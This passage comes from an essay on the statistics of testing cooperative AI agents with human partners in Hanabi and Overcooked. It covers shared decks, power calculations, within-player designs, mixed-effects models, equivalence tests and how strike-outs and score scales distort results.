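The Other-Play agent scores 7 points more than the self-play agent on deck 1, where it has the stronger partner, and 1 point more on deck 2. Its average lead of 4 points is correct because each agent has played once with each player, on each deck and in each position. If player A were 10 points better than player B, the self-play agent would score 6 points more on deck 2, but the Other-Play agent's average lead would still be 4.

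In the real experiment too, each person played once with each agent, so the 6.6-point gap between the averages does not come from one agent having stronger partners. Counting the decks each agent won ignores the size of each win, so differences in the partners' skill can affect the count. These differences are unlikely to explain a result of 15 wins to 3, but they could easily decide several decks in a closer contest.

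Pairs kept their points after a strike-out, but the published averages show that scoring those games as zero would not have reversed the two agents' ranking. The Other-Play agent's games earned 315 points in total. Nine of them ended in strike-outs with at most 24 points each, so the other 11 must have earned at least 99 points, or 4.95 per game over all 20 games. Only three of the self-play agent's games ended without a strike-out, and these were worth at most 75 points, or 3.75 per game over all 20. However, both agents would have scored zero on at least six decks, leaving fewer decks on which their scores could differ.

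Reusing a few decks is riskier. The older games that Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed include 240 first games, each played with one of five preset decks. This made the games fairly comparable, but one unusual deck could affect about a fifth of them. Using new decks for each small set of players avoids that problem and still gives every agent the same shuffles.

In Hanabi, an experimenter could also give one person the same deck twice, once with each agent. To make the deck harder to recognise, the experimenter could swap the colours, which doesn't change the difficulty, and have the person play a few other games in between. The experimenter would still need to ask whether anyone noticed the repeated deck.

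### Choosing the layouts

In Overcooked, the layout takes the place of the deck, but people need to learn each layout. One option is to assign each person to a single layout at random, as Zhang and colleagues did. Each person then plays with all the agents in a kitchen they come to know, but with two layouts, each layout gets only half of the players.

Li and colleagues had everyone play all five layouts in the same order. Each person played a layout once with each of their two agents before moving to the next, so they had almost the same experience of that layout in both games. Counter Circuit always came last, when people had had the most practice. A comparison of scores between layouts, which the researchers did not make, would therefore mix the effects of difficulty and experience.

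Sheng and Paleja also fixed the order of their three layouts, but people finished all three with one agent before starting with the next. This gives people longer to get to know each agent. They also have more practice each time they return to a layout, so the comparison depends more on varying the order of the agents.

### Which training run plays

Training the same method twice can produce two very different agents. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with one version of Other-Play, and their average cross-play score was 15.32, or 18.28 without the worst agent. For the experiment with people, the researchers used a stronger version of the method and picked the agent with the best cross-play score. They also used cross-play scores to pick the self-play agent from a set of published models.

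The choice was fair to both agents because it did not depend on the human scores. But the experiment compared one hand-picked agent with another, so it is weaker evidence of how well a typical run of either method would do.

Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents with each method and paired each person with one at random. Their averages therefore describe the methods better than tests of a single agent would, although no one agent played with many people. The number of training runs still limits the precision. If the true averages of different runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, a test of one run can easily misjudge the method by 2 points. Testing eight runs reduces the typical error to about 0.7 points, and recruiting more people cannot reduce it further. A company deciding whether to release a particular agent should have that agent play every game, because the average of eight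 others doesn't measure how well it plays.

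## How many players and how many games

The number of games a test needs depends on how small a difference it must detect, how widely scores vary, and how many of the games come from the same people. For Hanabi, the number ranges from fewer than a hundred games per agent to several thousand.

### Power

Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equally good agents and aim for 80% power to detect the smallest difference they care about.

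Suppose each agent plays n independent games, and the scores of single games have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two average scores then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided 5% test declares a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gap varies around the true gap, δ, and 80% of the time it is no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, δ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

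δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.80² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many games, and so does detecting the same difference when scores vary twice as much. Raising the power to 90% takes about a third more games.

### How widely scores vary

Few studies of human-AI play report σ, but many report the standard error of an average, which can be multiplied by the square root of the number of games to get σ. For the 56 testers who each played once with piKL3, the standard error was 1.28 points, so σ is 1.28 × √56 ≈ 9.6 points.

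| Games | Standard deviation | Games per agent to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| piKL3 with 56 testers of mixed skill | 9.6 | about 1,450 |
| Board game club in the Other-Play experiment | 5.4 | about 460 |
| H-group pairs on hanab.live | 2.16 | about 75 |

The figure for the club combines the standard errors that Hu and colleagues reported for their two agents, which were 1.23 and 1.18 points over 20 games each. The figure for the H-group pairs comes directly from Dizdarević and colleagues.

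The gap between 1,450 and 75 comes partly from the players and partly from the scoring rule. Under the published rules, a strike-out scores zero, so a mixed group produces many scores near 22, many zeros and little in between. Suppose 23% of games end in a strike-out, with an average of about 12 points scored by then and a standard deviation of 4, while the rest average 22.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5. The overall standard deviation is then 9.7 if strike-outs count as zero and 5.3 if pairs keep their points. The second figure is close to that for the club, where pairs did keep their points.

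Letting pairs keep their points after a strike-out does not necessarily reduce the number of games a test needs, because it can also shrink the difference between the agents. If a better agent cuts strike-outs from 23% to 18%, it gains 1.1 points per game when struck-out games score zero, but only 0.5 when pairs keep their points. Detecting the improvement would take about 1,080 games per agent under the first rule and 1,490 under the second.

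The spread of scores also depends on the partner. In the first piKL3 experiment, the 14 expert testers' scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points with human experts but 8.0 with piKL3. If someone used the 2.2-point figure to plan a test of piKL3 with experts, they would schedule about 80 games per agent instead of 1,000.

The figure of 75 games is also optimistic because the hanab.live collection is probably missing strike-outs, which score zero and would raise the spread far more than they would lower the average. If 1% of the pairs' games had been strike-outs, their average would have fallen by only 0.2 points, but the standard deviation would have risen from 2.16 to 3.1 and the number of games needed from about 75 to 155.

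Detecting small differences between agents is impractical with a group as varied as the 56 testers. They averaged 17.18 points with piKL3 and 16.73 with its rival, BR-BC. If the true difference were also 0.45 points, detecting it would take about 7,000 independent games with each agent. At the $13 a game that the second piKL3 experiment would have cost, the games with both agents would cost about $180,000.

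With 56 games per agent, the power to detect a true gap of 0.45 points was about 6%, barely above the 5% false-positive rate. An observed gap had to be at least 3.5 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result would have overstated the true gap at least about eightfold. When small studies report only significant differences, those differences therefore tend to be exaggerated.

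### Several games with the same person

The formula for n assumes that games are independent, but games played by the same person are not. Someone who shares an agent's convention will tend to do well with it every time, so their tenth game adds less information than a new player's first.

In a within-player comparison, each person plays m games with each of two agents, and the experimenter subtracts one average from the other. A person's general skill cancels out. Two sources of variation remain. One is chance in the individual games: if single scores vary around that person's average with an agent with a standard deviation of σ, this contributes 2σ²/m to the variance of the difference. The other is player-by-agent variation, τ², which is how much the true difference between the agents varies from one person to another. Averaging over N people divides both by N:

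variance of the average difference = τ²/N + 2σ²/(Nm)

Suppose τ is 3 points and σ is 6. The table compares three ways of playing 120 games with each agent.

| People | Games per person with each agent | τ²/N | 2σ²/(Nm) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

An analysis that treated all the games as independent would omit the τ² term. If people did not differ in general skill, it would give a standard error of 0.77 in each case, which is nearly right for 120 people but a third too small for 12.

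Extra games with the same people reduce only the second term, so the standard error cannot fall below τ/√N. For 12 people that limit is 0.87 points. However many games those 12 people played, the result would be less precise than one from 120 people who each played one game with each agent.

The number of people needed for 80% power follows from the same formula:

N ≈ 7.85 × (τ² + 2σ²/m) / δ²

To detect a difference of 2 points, an experimenter needs about 159 people if each plays one game with each agent, 65 if each plays three, or 32 if each plays ten. The experimenter needs at least 18 people however many games each one plays. The smallest of these figures are slightly too low, because the formula treats the standard error as known when the experimenter has to estimate it.

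One game each makes the best use of games but not always of money, because every new person needs recruiting and teaching. If preparing a person costs c and one more game with each agent costs g, the cheapest design has

m = √(2σ²c / (τ²g))

With the same τ and σ, if preparation takes 20 minutes and two games of Hanabi take 40, the best choice is two games per agent. In a short video game where preparation takes 15 minutes and two games take 2 minutes, the best choice would be about eight games per agent if the ratio of σ to τ were the same.

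These results depend on τ, which studies seldom report. It can be estimated when people play each agent more than once. For example, each person might play three games with each of two agents. If the difference between a person's two average scores has a variance of 33 across people, and repeated games give σ = 6, chance accounts for 2 × 36/3 = 24 of that variance. The remaining 9 is τ², so τ is 3.

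The second piKL3 experiment shows how much this can matter. No expert could play more than 20 games, so its 224 valid games came from at least 12 experts. piKL3 led by 1.02 points, with a standard error of 0.79 if the games are treated as independent. The standard deviation of the game scores was about 5.9, so if there were 12 experts and τ was 3, the true standard error would have been close to the 1.16 in the table, which is larger than the lead. If τ was near zero, the published analysis would have been about right, or even too cautious because its error also included differences in general skill.

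A modest group can be enough to detect a larger difference. Under the same assumptions, the Johns Hopkins plan of 21 people and two games per agent gives a standard error of 1.46 points and just under 80% power to detect a 4-point lead like Cyclone's.

### Sample sizes in recent studies

Most recent studies recruited between 20 and 100 people, and few explained why. Two studies differ sharply in how many games each person plays. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues had 40 people from Prolific play one round of Overcooked with each of six agents (*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, 2025). Simmons, De Ath and Everson plan to have 100 people land a simulated spacecraft with four types of agent, with the person and the agent controlling different thrusters (*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned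 Control*, 2026). Each person will play 20 episodes of about ten seconds with each type.

| Study | People | Games per person with each agent | Reason given in the main text for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 20 | 1 | None |
| *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, first experiment | 56 | 1 | Difficulty of recruiting people and arranging anonymous human pairs |
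| Same paper, second experiment | At least 12 | Up to 10 | Budget and the work of managing players |
| *CooT* | 36 | 8 | None |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 | 1 | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 1 | None |
| *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* | 38 | 4, in one condition only | Similar studies, recruitment limits and an expected large effect |
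| Simmons and colleagues (planned) | 100 | 20 | None |

A small sample can be enough when the difference is large. With 20 people, the Other-Play experiment had 80% power to detect a gap of about 4.8 points, and it found one of 6.6. The first piKL3 experiment had nearly three times as many people but could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more, because its scores varied much more.

A study can also have more people than games behind each comparison. Chaudhary and colleagues had 40 people but split the games between two layouts, so each agent played an average of 20 games per layout.

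*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* reports its limits more openly than most papers do. The researchers aimed for 30 people and ended up with 38, of whom 14 received no explanations from the agent, 14 received text explanations and 10 received audio. They calculated afterwards that they had 80% power to detect an effect of explanations only if it was at least 0.86 standard deviations, and a difference between text and audio only if it was at least 1.12 standard deviations.

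A difference of 0.86 standard deviations is about 18 points, or nearly one soup per game. The group without explanations scored 11 points more than the others, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.136). The threshold of 0.86 matches a one-sided test, but the p-value comes from a two-sided test, for which the threshold would be about 0.97. Detecting a difference of the observed size, about half a standard deviation, would take roughly 60 people in each of two equal groups. The researchers called their work exploratory, which is fair for a study of this size.

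Readers can check a study's precision only if they know what its error figures mean. The table of human results in *CooT* gives average scores of 63.5 ± 9.5 for the CooT agent and 53.0 ± 5.1 for the runner-up, but doesn't define the ±. If these are standard errors, the gap of 10.5 points is no larger than its standard error. If they are standard deviations of the 36 people's averages, the gap is almost six times its standard error, even before accounting for the same people having played with both agents.

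An unsuitable statistical test can also increase the number of people a study needs. Zhang and colleagues compared scores with Welch's t-test, which assumes that the scores for two agents come from different people, but each person had played with every agent. Suppose people's general skill has a standard deviation of 5 points, with τ = 3 and σ = 6 as before. If each person plays one game with each agent, Welch's test needs about 60% more people than a paired test, which uses the difference between each person's scores with the two agents.

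Simmons and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging each person's 20 episodes with each type of agent before comparing the types, which will reduce their 8,000 episodes with agents to 400 averages. They will also train ten copies of each type and have ten people play with each copy, so that their statistical model can account for differences between training runs.

### Planning the test

Planning a study starts with choosing the smallest score difference that would change a decision. In Overcooked, that might be one soup per game. In Hanabi, a point is worth more near the top of the scale. The piKL3 researchers noted that training an agent to improve from 20 points to 21 takes about as much time and data as reaching 20 from nothing. The difference found in an earlier small study is a poor target because it may be exaggerated.

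The number of games needed can also depend on the measure the experimenter chooses. If the differences observed in the second piKL3 experiment were the true ones and the games were independent, 80% power would take about 520 games per agent for the average score but about 350 for the share of perfect games. Choosing between the measures after seeing the results would make it more likely that an agent with no real advantage appears better by chance.

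The next step is a pilot, a small trial run to find out how much scores vary. Its players should come from the intended pool and play with both agents. In the pilot by Simmons and colleagues, 20 people each played ten episodes alone. Those games can be used to estimate how much people differ in general skill, which a within-player comparison cancels out, but they can't be used to estimate τ.

A pilot study gives only a rough estimate of how much the difference between two agents' scores varies from person to person. If 12 people play with both agents and their score differences have a standard deviation of 9 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 6.4 to 15.3. To detect an average difference of 2 points, the experimenter might need anywhere from 80 to 460 people. It is safer to plan for a standard deviation above the pilot's estimate.

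The formulas also assume that averages follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for a small test in which many games score zero. Simmons and colleagues expect a similar problem, because their pilot players tended either to land consistently or hardly ever. Simulation can check the plan:

1. Create N imaginary people. Give each a strike-out rate and a typical completed score with each agent, using the pilot to decide how much these vary.
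2. Generate m games for each person with each agent, and run the planned analysis on the scores.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and count how often the analysis finds a difference. That share is the power.
4. Set the true difference to zero and repeat. The analysis should now find a difference about 5% of the time.

The experimenter can then change N and m until the power is high enough. Simmons and colleagues used real results in a similar way to decide how many starting positions they needed to judge whether an agent had improved during training. They ran a selection of agents from 100 fixed positions, then tested for improvement using 10 of the positions, then 20, and so on. Fifty positions were enough to distinguish typical improvements from chance.

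Comparing several agents requires more people. A researcher who compares a new agent with five others and divides the 5% error rate equally between the comparisons needs about 50% more people. Simmons and colleagues will claim success only if their agent beats all three of its rivals, so they don't need to divide the error rate, but this requirement lowers the overall power. With 80% power for each comparison, the chance that all three succeed is 51% if the comparisons are independent, and could be as low as 40% if they are not.

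The plan also needs a stopping rule. An experimenter who checks the results five times at equal intervals, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference between two equally good agents. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of people in advance and test once. An experimenter who wants the option to stop early can instead require p < 0.016 at each of the five checks, which keeps the overall error rate at about 5%.

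If the pilot was too small to trust, the experimenter can recalculate the sample size partway through from the spread of the differences, without looking at which agent is ahead. This has little effect on the false-positive rate. The quota should be a number of people who have finished, not a number of games, because a few enthusiasts could otherwise fill it.

Registering the plan before the first game lets readers check that the experimenter followed it. For their Hanabi benchmark, Dizdarević and colleagues require researchers to register an evaluation before getting access to 1,000 games with human proxies.

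### Testing whether an agent is as good as a human

A claim that an agent is as good as a human partner needs a different test, because an ordinary test can fail to find a difference either when the partners are equally good or when the study is too small. Chaudhary and colleagues found no significant difference between their agent and the previous best one in the Counter Circuit layout, and suggested that both were close to the best possible play there. But with about 20 games per agent, the two could still have differed noticeably. Even equal scores would not show how close either agent came to the score ceiling.

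An equivalence test starts from a margin, the largest difference the experimenter is willing to ignore. The experimenter calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares the partners equivalent if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. A small study has a wide interval and will usually fail the test, so a lack of data is unlikely to be mistaken for equivalence.

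A test of whether an agent is "at least as good as a human" is called a non-inferiority test, and it uses only the lower end of the interval. In the first piKL3 experiment, the testers averaged 2.64 points more with piKL3 than with the human experts. Treating the two sets of scores as independent gives a standard error of 1.95 and a 90% interval from −0.6 to 5.8. With a margin of 1 point, piKL3 passes as at least as good as the human experts for this mix of testers, because −0.6 is above −1. The same figures do not establish that it was better, because a two-sided test gives p = 0.18.

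The answer changes for the 14 expert testers, who averaged 3.85 points less with piKL3 than with the human experts. The interval runs from about 7.5 points worse to roughly level, so piKL3 fails with any reasonable margin. An ordinary 5% test adjusted for the small sample would probably find no significant difference either, which a careless reader could mistake for evidence that piKL3 suits experts as well as a human does.

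The number of games needed depends largely on the margin. If the two partners are truly equal and scores vary as much as those of the 56 testers, a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points needs about 285 independent games with each partner for 80% power. A margin of 1 point needs about 1,140. A two-sided equivalence test needs about 395 games with each partner for a 2-point margin and 1,580 for a 1-point margin. The experimenter should choose the margin before the games begin, since almost any agent passes if the margin is wide enough.

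The number of human partners also affects the precision of the baseline. If people's average scores as partners have a standard deviation of 2 points, and only four partners supply the baseline, the choice of those four adds a standard error of 1 point. Recruiting more players to play with the same four partners does not reduce this error.

### Correcting for luck

Researchers can get more information from each game by correcting the score for luck. They can do this with a control variate, which is a quantity that is correlated with the score and has a known average. In Hanabi, it could be the difficulty of the deck. Before the test, two programs play each deck many times, along with a large sample of other decks. If the programs score 2 points below their average on a deck, the experimenter adds part of those 2 points to the human-AI score on that deck.

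If C is the deck's score with the programs, the corrected score is

Y − b × (C − average of C)

The best value of b is the covariance of Y and C divided by the variance of C. With that value, the correction reduces the variance of the scores by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between Y and C. A correlation of 0.5 would cut the 1,450 games needed for the mixed group to about 1,090, while a correlation of 0.3 would cut them only to about 1,320. The experimenter should set b in advance, using data from other games.

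The agents in the Other-Play experiment played the same decks. When that isn't possible, a control variate is useful. However, decks that are hard for two well-matched programs may not be the ones on which a beginner strikes out, so the correlation between the programs' scores and the beginner's could be low.

A finer correction works draw by draw. Suppose ten cards are unseen and three of them would help the pair. A program estimates that the pair will finish with 18 points after drawing a helpful card and 16 after any other, so the expected score before the draw is 0.3 × 18 + 0.7 × 16 = 16.6. If a helpful card comes, the experimenter subtracts 1.4 points for good luck, and otherwise adds 0.6 for bad luck. On average, these corrections cancel out:

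0.3 × (−1.4) + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0

The corrections cancel out on average even if the program's estimates are poor, because the chances of each draw are known. Poor estimates make the correction less effective but do not favour either agent. The same method works for an agent that chooses its moves at random with known probabilities.

This correction does not work for the person's moves. Nobody knows how likely the player was to give a different hint or play a different card, so the experimenter cannot calculate an average to compare the move with. A model of human play could supply estimates, but its errors would bias the corrected score, perhaps by a different amount for each agent. Correcting for something the agent influences, such as the number of hints the person gave, is also a mistake, because it can remove part of the difference the test is meant to measure.

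Correcting for the cards therefore has a limited benefit when most of the variation comes from differences between people. If the cards account for 20% of the chance variation in a person's games, a perfect correction would reduce the standard error from 0.91 to 0.84 points in the example with 40 people and three games per agent. With 12 people and ten games, it would reduce the standard error only from 1.16 to 1.11, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from how differently the people respond to the two agents.

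## Analysing results from players of different skill

An average over a mixed group can hide that an agent suits some players better than others. Zhang and colleagues found that their Overcooked agent adjusts to its partner's skill. With a well-trained artificial partner, it drops its onion in the nearest pot and relies on the partner to add more. With a less trained one, it tends to fill a different pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. An agent that cannot adjust might do well only with strong partners. To tell such a pattern from chance, an analyst has to separate the agent's effect from the players' skill, the decks and the luck of single games.

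### Building the model

The usual tool is a mixed-effects model. Its fixed effects are the quantities the experimenter wants to estimate, such as the difference between two agents. Its random effects describe how much people or decks vary in the populations they came from. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, build such a model one term at a time for psychology experiments. The same steps suit a Hanabi test in which each person plays several games with each of two agents.

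The simplest model includes only the agent and chance, so it mistakenly treats 240 games from 12 people as 240 independent observations. Barr and colleagues illustrate the mistake with an invented trial of two cat foods. Only seven cats ate the trial's 56 meals, so it provides less evidence than the number of meals suggests.

A random intercept is a random effect that shifts all of one person's scores by the same amount, so it accounts for that person's general skill. Without it, differences in skill count as random variation and can hide a real difference between the agents. If two people play together with one agent, each team gets an intercept instead of each person. Sheng and Paleja had 20 people play in ten such teams and compared the agents within each team.

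A random effect for each deck accounts for differences in difficulty between shuffles. Without it, the analysis treats ten games with one easy deck as ten independent pieces of evidence that the agent is good. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* warns that an analysis with random effects only for participants may reach conclusions that hold only for the stimuli used. Similarly, results from five decks may not hold for others. If every game has a fresh shuffle, this term is unnecessary because the model cannot separate the deck's effect from other chance variation between games.

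The model so far assumes that one agent's lead over the other is the same for everybody. Adding a random agent effect for each person, called a random slope, lets the lead vary between people. Without it, a few people who happen to suit one agent can make that agent look better for everyone. In the earlier example of 12 people who play ten games with each agent, a model with only a random intercept gives a standard error for the average lead of about 0.80 points instead of 1.16. It would give a significant difference between two equally good agents about 18% of the time, instead of 5%.

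The last step adds player skill to the model, along with an interaction between skill and agent. The skill term accounts for the higher scores that experts get with any partner. The interaction measures how much the agent's lead changes with skill. Without the interaction, the model gives a single average lead, which depends on how many beginners and experts took part.

The full model is:

score = average + agent + skill + agent × skill + person + deck + person's response to the agent + chance

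In lme4, a widely used package for the programming language R, the analyst would write this model as `score ~ agent * skill + (1 + agent | person) + (1 | deck)`.

The random slope matters even more when testing the interaction between skill and agent. Each person has only one skill level, so the test compares how different people respond to the agents, and extra games with the same people don't increase the number of people compared. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated experiments with 24 people and no true interaction. Without the slope, the analysis found a significant interaction in 17% of experiments when each person repeated each condition four times, 27% with eight repeats and 40% with 16. With the slope, the rate stayed at about 6%.

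Barr and colleagues recommend including every random effect that the design makes possible. This reduces statistical power when some of that variation does not exist. In *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) simulated experiments with 50 people and 20 test items in which everyone responded to the treatment in the same way. The full model detected a real effect 36% of the time, compared with 46% for a model with only random intercepts. Matuschek and colleagues suggest dropping terms that the data do not support, using a lenient test (p = 0.2 instead of 0.05) so that useful terms are likely to stay. Barr and colleagues object that small experiments often fail to detect real variation.

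The objection is strong in tests of cooperative agents, because an agent's conventions suit some people and clash with those of others. An analyst should therefore keep the random slope for people. If the software cannot fit the full model, it is better to drop the correlation between people's general skill and their response to the agent than to drop the slope.

A test in which each person plays one game with each agent is an exception. Barr points out that such data cannot separate a person's response to an agent from chance, and that the model does not have to separate them. With two agents, the model then amounts to a paired test on the difference between each person's two scores.

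### The planned 100-person study

Simmons and colleagues plan to use a mixed-effects model in their spacecraft-landing study of 100 people and four types of agent. The study was still only scheduled when they wrote their paper, and no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

Each person will meet the agents in random order, and will play 20 episodes alone beforehand and 20 more alone afterwards. The researchers will fit this model to each person's average score with each type of agent:

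average score = agent type + person + training run + error

The person term is a random intercept that accounts for differences in skill between players. These differences were large in the pilot, where people's average solo scores had a standard deviation of 211 points. If people varied as much when playing with the agents, a model without the person term would give the difference between two agent types a standard error of about 30 points. That is much larger than the 7 points by which the three best types differed when playing with artificial partners.

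A random intercept is mostly enough for the main comparison, because averaging leaves one number for each pairing of person and agent type. Differences in how people respond to the agents then become part of the error, so the standard error accounts for them.

However, the model assumes that this error is equally large for every agent type. Suppose the difference between the new agent and one rival has a standard deviation of 40 points across people, the difference between the new agent and a second rival has a standard deviation of 80, and the model uses the average of the two variances. If all three agents were equally good, the model would show a significant difference from the second rival about 12% of the time and from the first far less than 1% of the time.

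The researchers could check their result without this assumption. The 100 people form ten batches of ten, and each batch plays with its own training run of every agent type. The researchers could average the difference between two types within each batch and run a simple t-test on the ten independent values. The average difference would then have to exceed about 2.3 standard errors, instead of 2.0, to be significant.

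The random intercept alone may not be enough for the secondary analyses, which test whether the new agent helps inexperienced players most, an interaction between agent and skill. If the researchers analyse single episodes, each person contributes 20 episodes with each agent type, more than the 16 repeats that produced 40% false positives in Barr's simulations. The model would then need a term for each person's response to each agent type.

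If players split into those who land consistently and those who hardly ever do, as in the pilot, the researchers plan to model the person term with two bell curves instead of one. This should make little difference when comparing the same person's scores with different partners, because general skill cancels out. A bigger concern is that people who already land consistently have little to gain from any partner. If an agent adds 60 points for people who struggle and nothing for the others, the average gain of 30 points in an evenly mixed group describes neither half.

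The first 20 solo episodes could identify the weaker and stronger halves of the players more directly than questions about gaming experience. The researchers would do better to use the last 20 solo episodes to measure how much each half gains over playing alone. Some people in the weaker half will have had bad luck in the first 20, so their scores would rise even with a useless agent. The last 20 avoid that problem, although scores in them also reflect practice.

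### Testing the reversal in the piKL3 experiment

Beginners did better with the piKL3 agent as a partner than with human experts, while experts did worse with it. We can roughly test this reversal using the averages and standard errors in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. If the averages are independent, the standard error of the difference between two of them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For beginners, this gives √(2.65² + 2.63²) ≈ 3.73.

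| | piKL3's lead over human experts | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With beginners | 5.35 | 3.73 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| With experts | −3.85 | 2.22 | −1.7 | 0.08 |
| Difference between the leads | 9.20 | 4.34 | 2.1 | 0.03 |

Neither lead is statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them is significant at the 5% level. This is moderate evidence that the better partner depends on the player's skill. The size of the difference is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 17.7 points.

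The comparison of beginners with experts is also only one of nine such comparisons that an analyst could pick from the table, which has three skill groups and three kinds of partner once the two newcomers are excluded. If nine independent comparisons had no true differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 37%. These nine overlap, so the exact chance is different, but a p-value of 0.03 is clearly weaker evidence than it looks.

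Testing whether piKL3's lead is the same in all three groups avoids picking two of them. The test adds up the squared deviations of each group's lead from the average lead, weighting both the average and the deviations by precision. The total is 6.9, which gives p ≈ 0.03 for three groups. The reversal therefore does not depend on leaving out the intermediates, although this test covers only one of the three pairs of partners.

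BR-BC, the other agent in the experiment, shows a larger reversal. It scored 5.70 points more than the human experts when partnered with beginners but 6.21 points fewer when partnered with experts, a difference of 11.91 points (standard error 4.36). This suggests that the pattern has more to do with how well experts play together than with anything special about piKL3, although it is not independent confirmation because both calculations use the same games with human experts. The corresponding difference between the two agents is only 2.7 points (standard error 4.8), so there is no good evidence that either suits a particular skill level better than the other.

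A few games have a large effect on the result. Judging from the averages and standard errors, expert testers struck out, scoring zero, in about two of their 14 games with piKL3 and in none with human experts. Those two games account for about 3.2 of the 3.85 points by which piKL3 trailed. If one of them had ended with 22 points, the p-value for the reversal would have risen to about 0.06.

The calculation also ignores that the same people played with each partner. If people who did well with one partner also tended to do well with the other, the true standard errors are smaller and the evidence is stronger. With a correlation of 0.3 in both groups, z would be about 2.5. The correlation could also be negative, for example if people who knew the human experts' conventions tended to clash with the agent. At −0.3, z would be about 1.9. Anyone with the individual scores could settle this by calculating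 the difference between each tester's scores with the two partners.

### Putting different groups on one scale

Beginners and experts score so differently that analysts often convert their scores to a common scale. The table shows several such conversions for piKL3. The ceilings used in the last row (17 points for beginners, 21 for intermediates and 24 for experts) are assumptions, since nobody knows the real ones.

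| | Beginners | Intermediates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 14.47 | 18.52 | 19.29 |
| Raw difference from human experts | +5.35 | +3.95 | −3.85 |
| Share of the 25-point maximum | 58% | 74% | 77% |
| Ratio to the score with human experts | 159% | 127% | 83% |
| Shortfall from the assumed ceiling | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.7 |

piKL3 does best with experts when its score is taken as a share of the maximum, but worst with them when it is taken as a ratio to the human baseline. The shortfall is also largest with experts, but only because of the assumed ceilings. If the ceiling for beginners were 20, their shortfall would be 5.5 points, the largest of the three groups.

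These scales can also rank agents differently. Subtracting a baseline or a ceiling lowers both agents' scores in a group by the same amount, and dividing by 25 shrinks all scores by the same factor, so neither step changes which agent has the higher average. Dividing by a number that differs between groups can change the ranking, because points from some groups then count for more. When scores are divided by the human baseline, a point gained with beginners counts about 2.5 times as much as a point gained with experts.

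The choice of scale reverses the order of the two agents. If the three groups have equal weight, piKL3 has the higher average score, at 17.4 points to BR-BC's 17.1, but BR-BC has the higher average ratio to the human baseline, at 123.1% to piKL3's 123.0%. The first gap is well within the margin of error and the second is negligible, so a claim that either agent won would depend on which scale was used. Best Response Proximity can reorder agents in the same way.

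Ratios are also unreliable when the baseline is low or uncertain. Beginners playing with human experts averaged 9.12 points, with a standard error of 2.65. If the true baseline were one standard error higher, piKL3's ratio would fall from 159% to 123%, and if it were one standard error lower, it would rise to 224%. For newcomers the baseline is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

Raw averages have the opposite problem in Overcooked, where some layouts allow far more points than others. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports scores for a new agent and a simpler one with 12 artificial partners. When both had trained on the same varied set of partners, the new agent led by 842 to 470 in an open kitchen but trailed by 57 to 79 in Forced Coordination. The simpler agent scored 39% more points in Forced Coordination, but its 22-point lead there barely affects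 an average of raw scores. Reporting each layout separately avoids having to decide how to weight them.

None of these conversions changes which partner has the higher average within a single group, so if one partner leads with beginners and the other with experts, that remains true on every scale. The choice of scale can, however, change which group shows the larger lead. Suppose agent A averages 10 points with beginners and 20 with experts, while agent B averages 8 and 17. A's lead grows with skill in points, from 2 to 3, but shrinks as a percentage, from 25% to 18%. An analyst who wants to claim that A helps one group more should choose the scale before seeing the scores and explain why it suits the purpose.

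### Scores piled up at zero or 25

The standard mixed-effects model assumes that chance variation follows a bell curve and is equally large in every group. Hanabi scores often break both assumptions. Beginners' scores with human experts had a standard deviation of about 10.9 points, compared with 2.2 for experts' scores. A model that uses a single value for both groups underestimates the uncertainty in beginners' results and overestimates it in experts' results.

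Strike-outs cause most of this. The averages and standard errors imply roughly these numbers of games scoring zero:

| Testers | With human experts | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners (17) | 10 | 6 |
| Intermediates (23) | 8 | 4 |
| Experts (14) | 0 | 2 |

The median, or middle score, can mislead with this many zeros, although analysts sometimes use it when a few extreme values distort the average. It exaggerates piKL3's benefit for beginners. Their median is zero with human experts, because more than half of those games were strike-outs, and probably about 20 with piKL3, but their average rises by only 5.35 points. For intermediates, piKL3 halved the number of strike-outs, but the median misses this benefit. It would hardly change because most games were completed with either partner.

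A report is more informative if it gives the strike-out rate and the average score in completed games alongside the overall average. A mixed-effects model can also predict the probability of a strike-out instead of the score.

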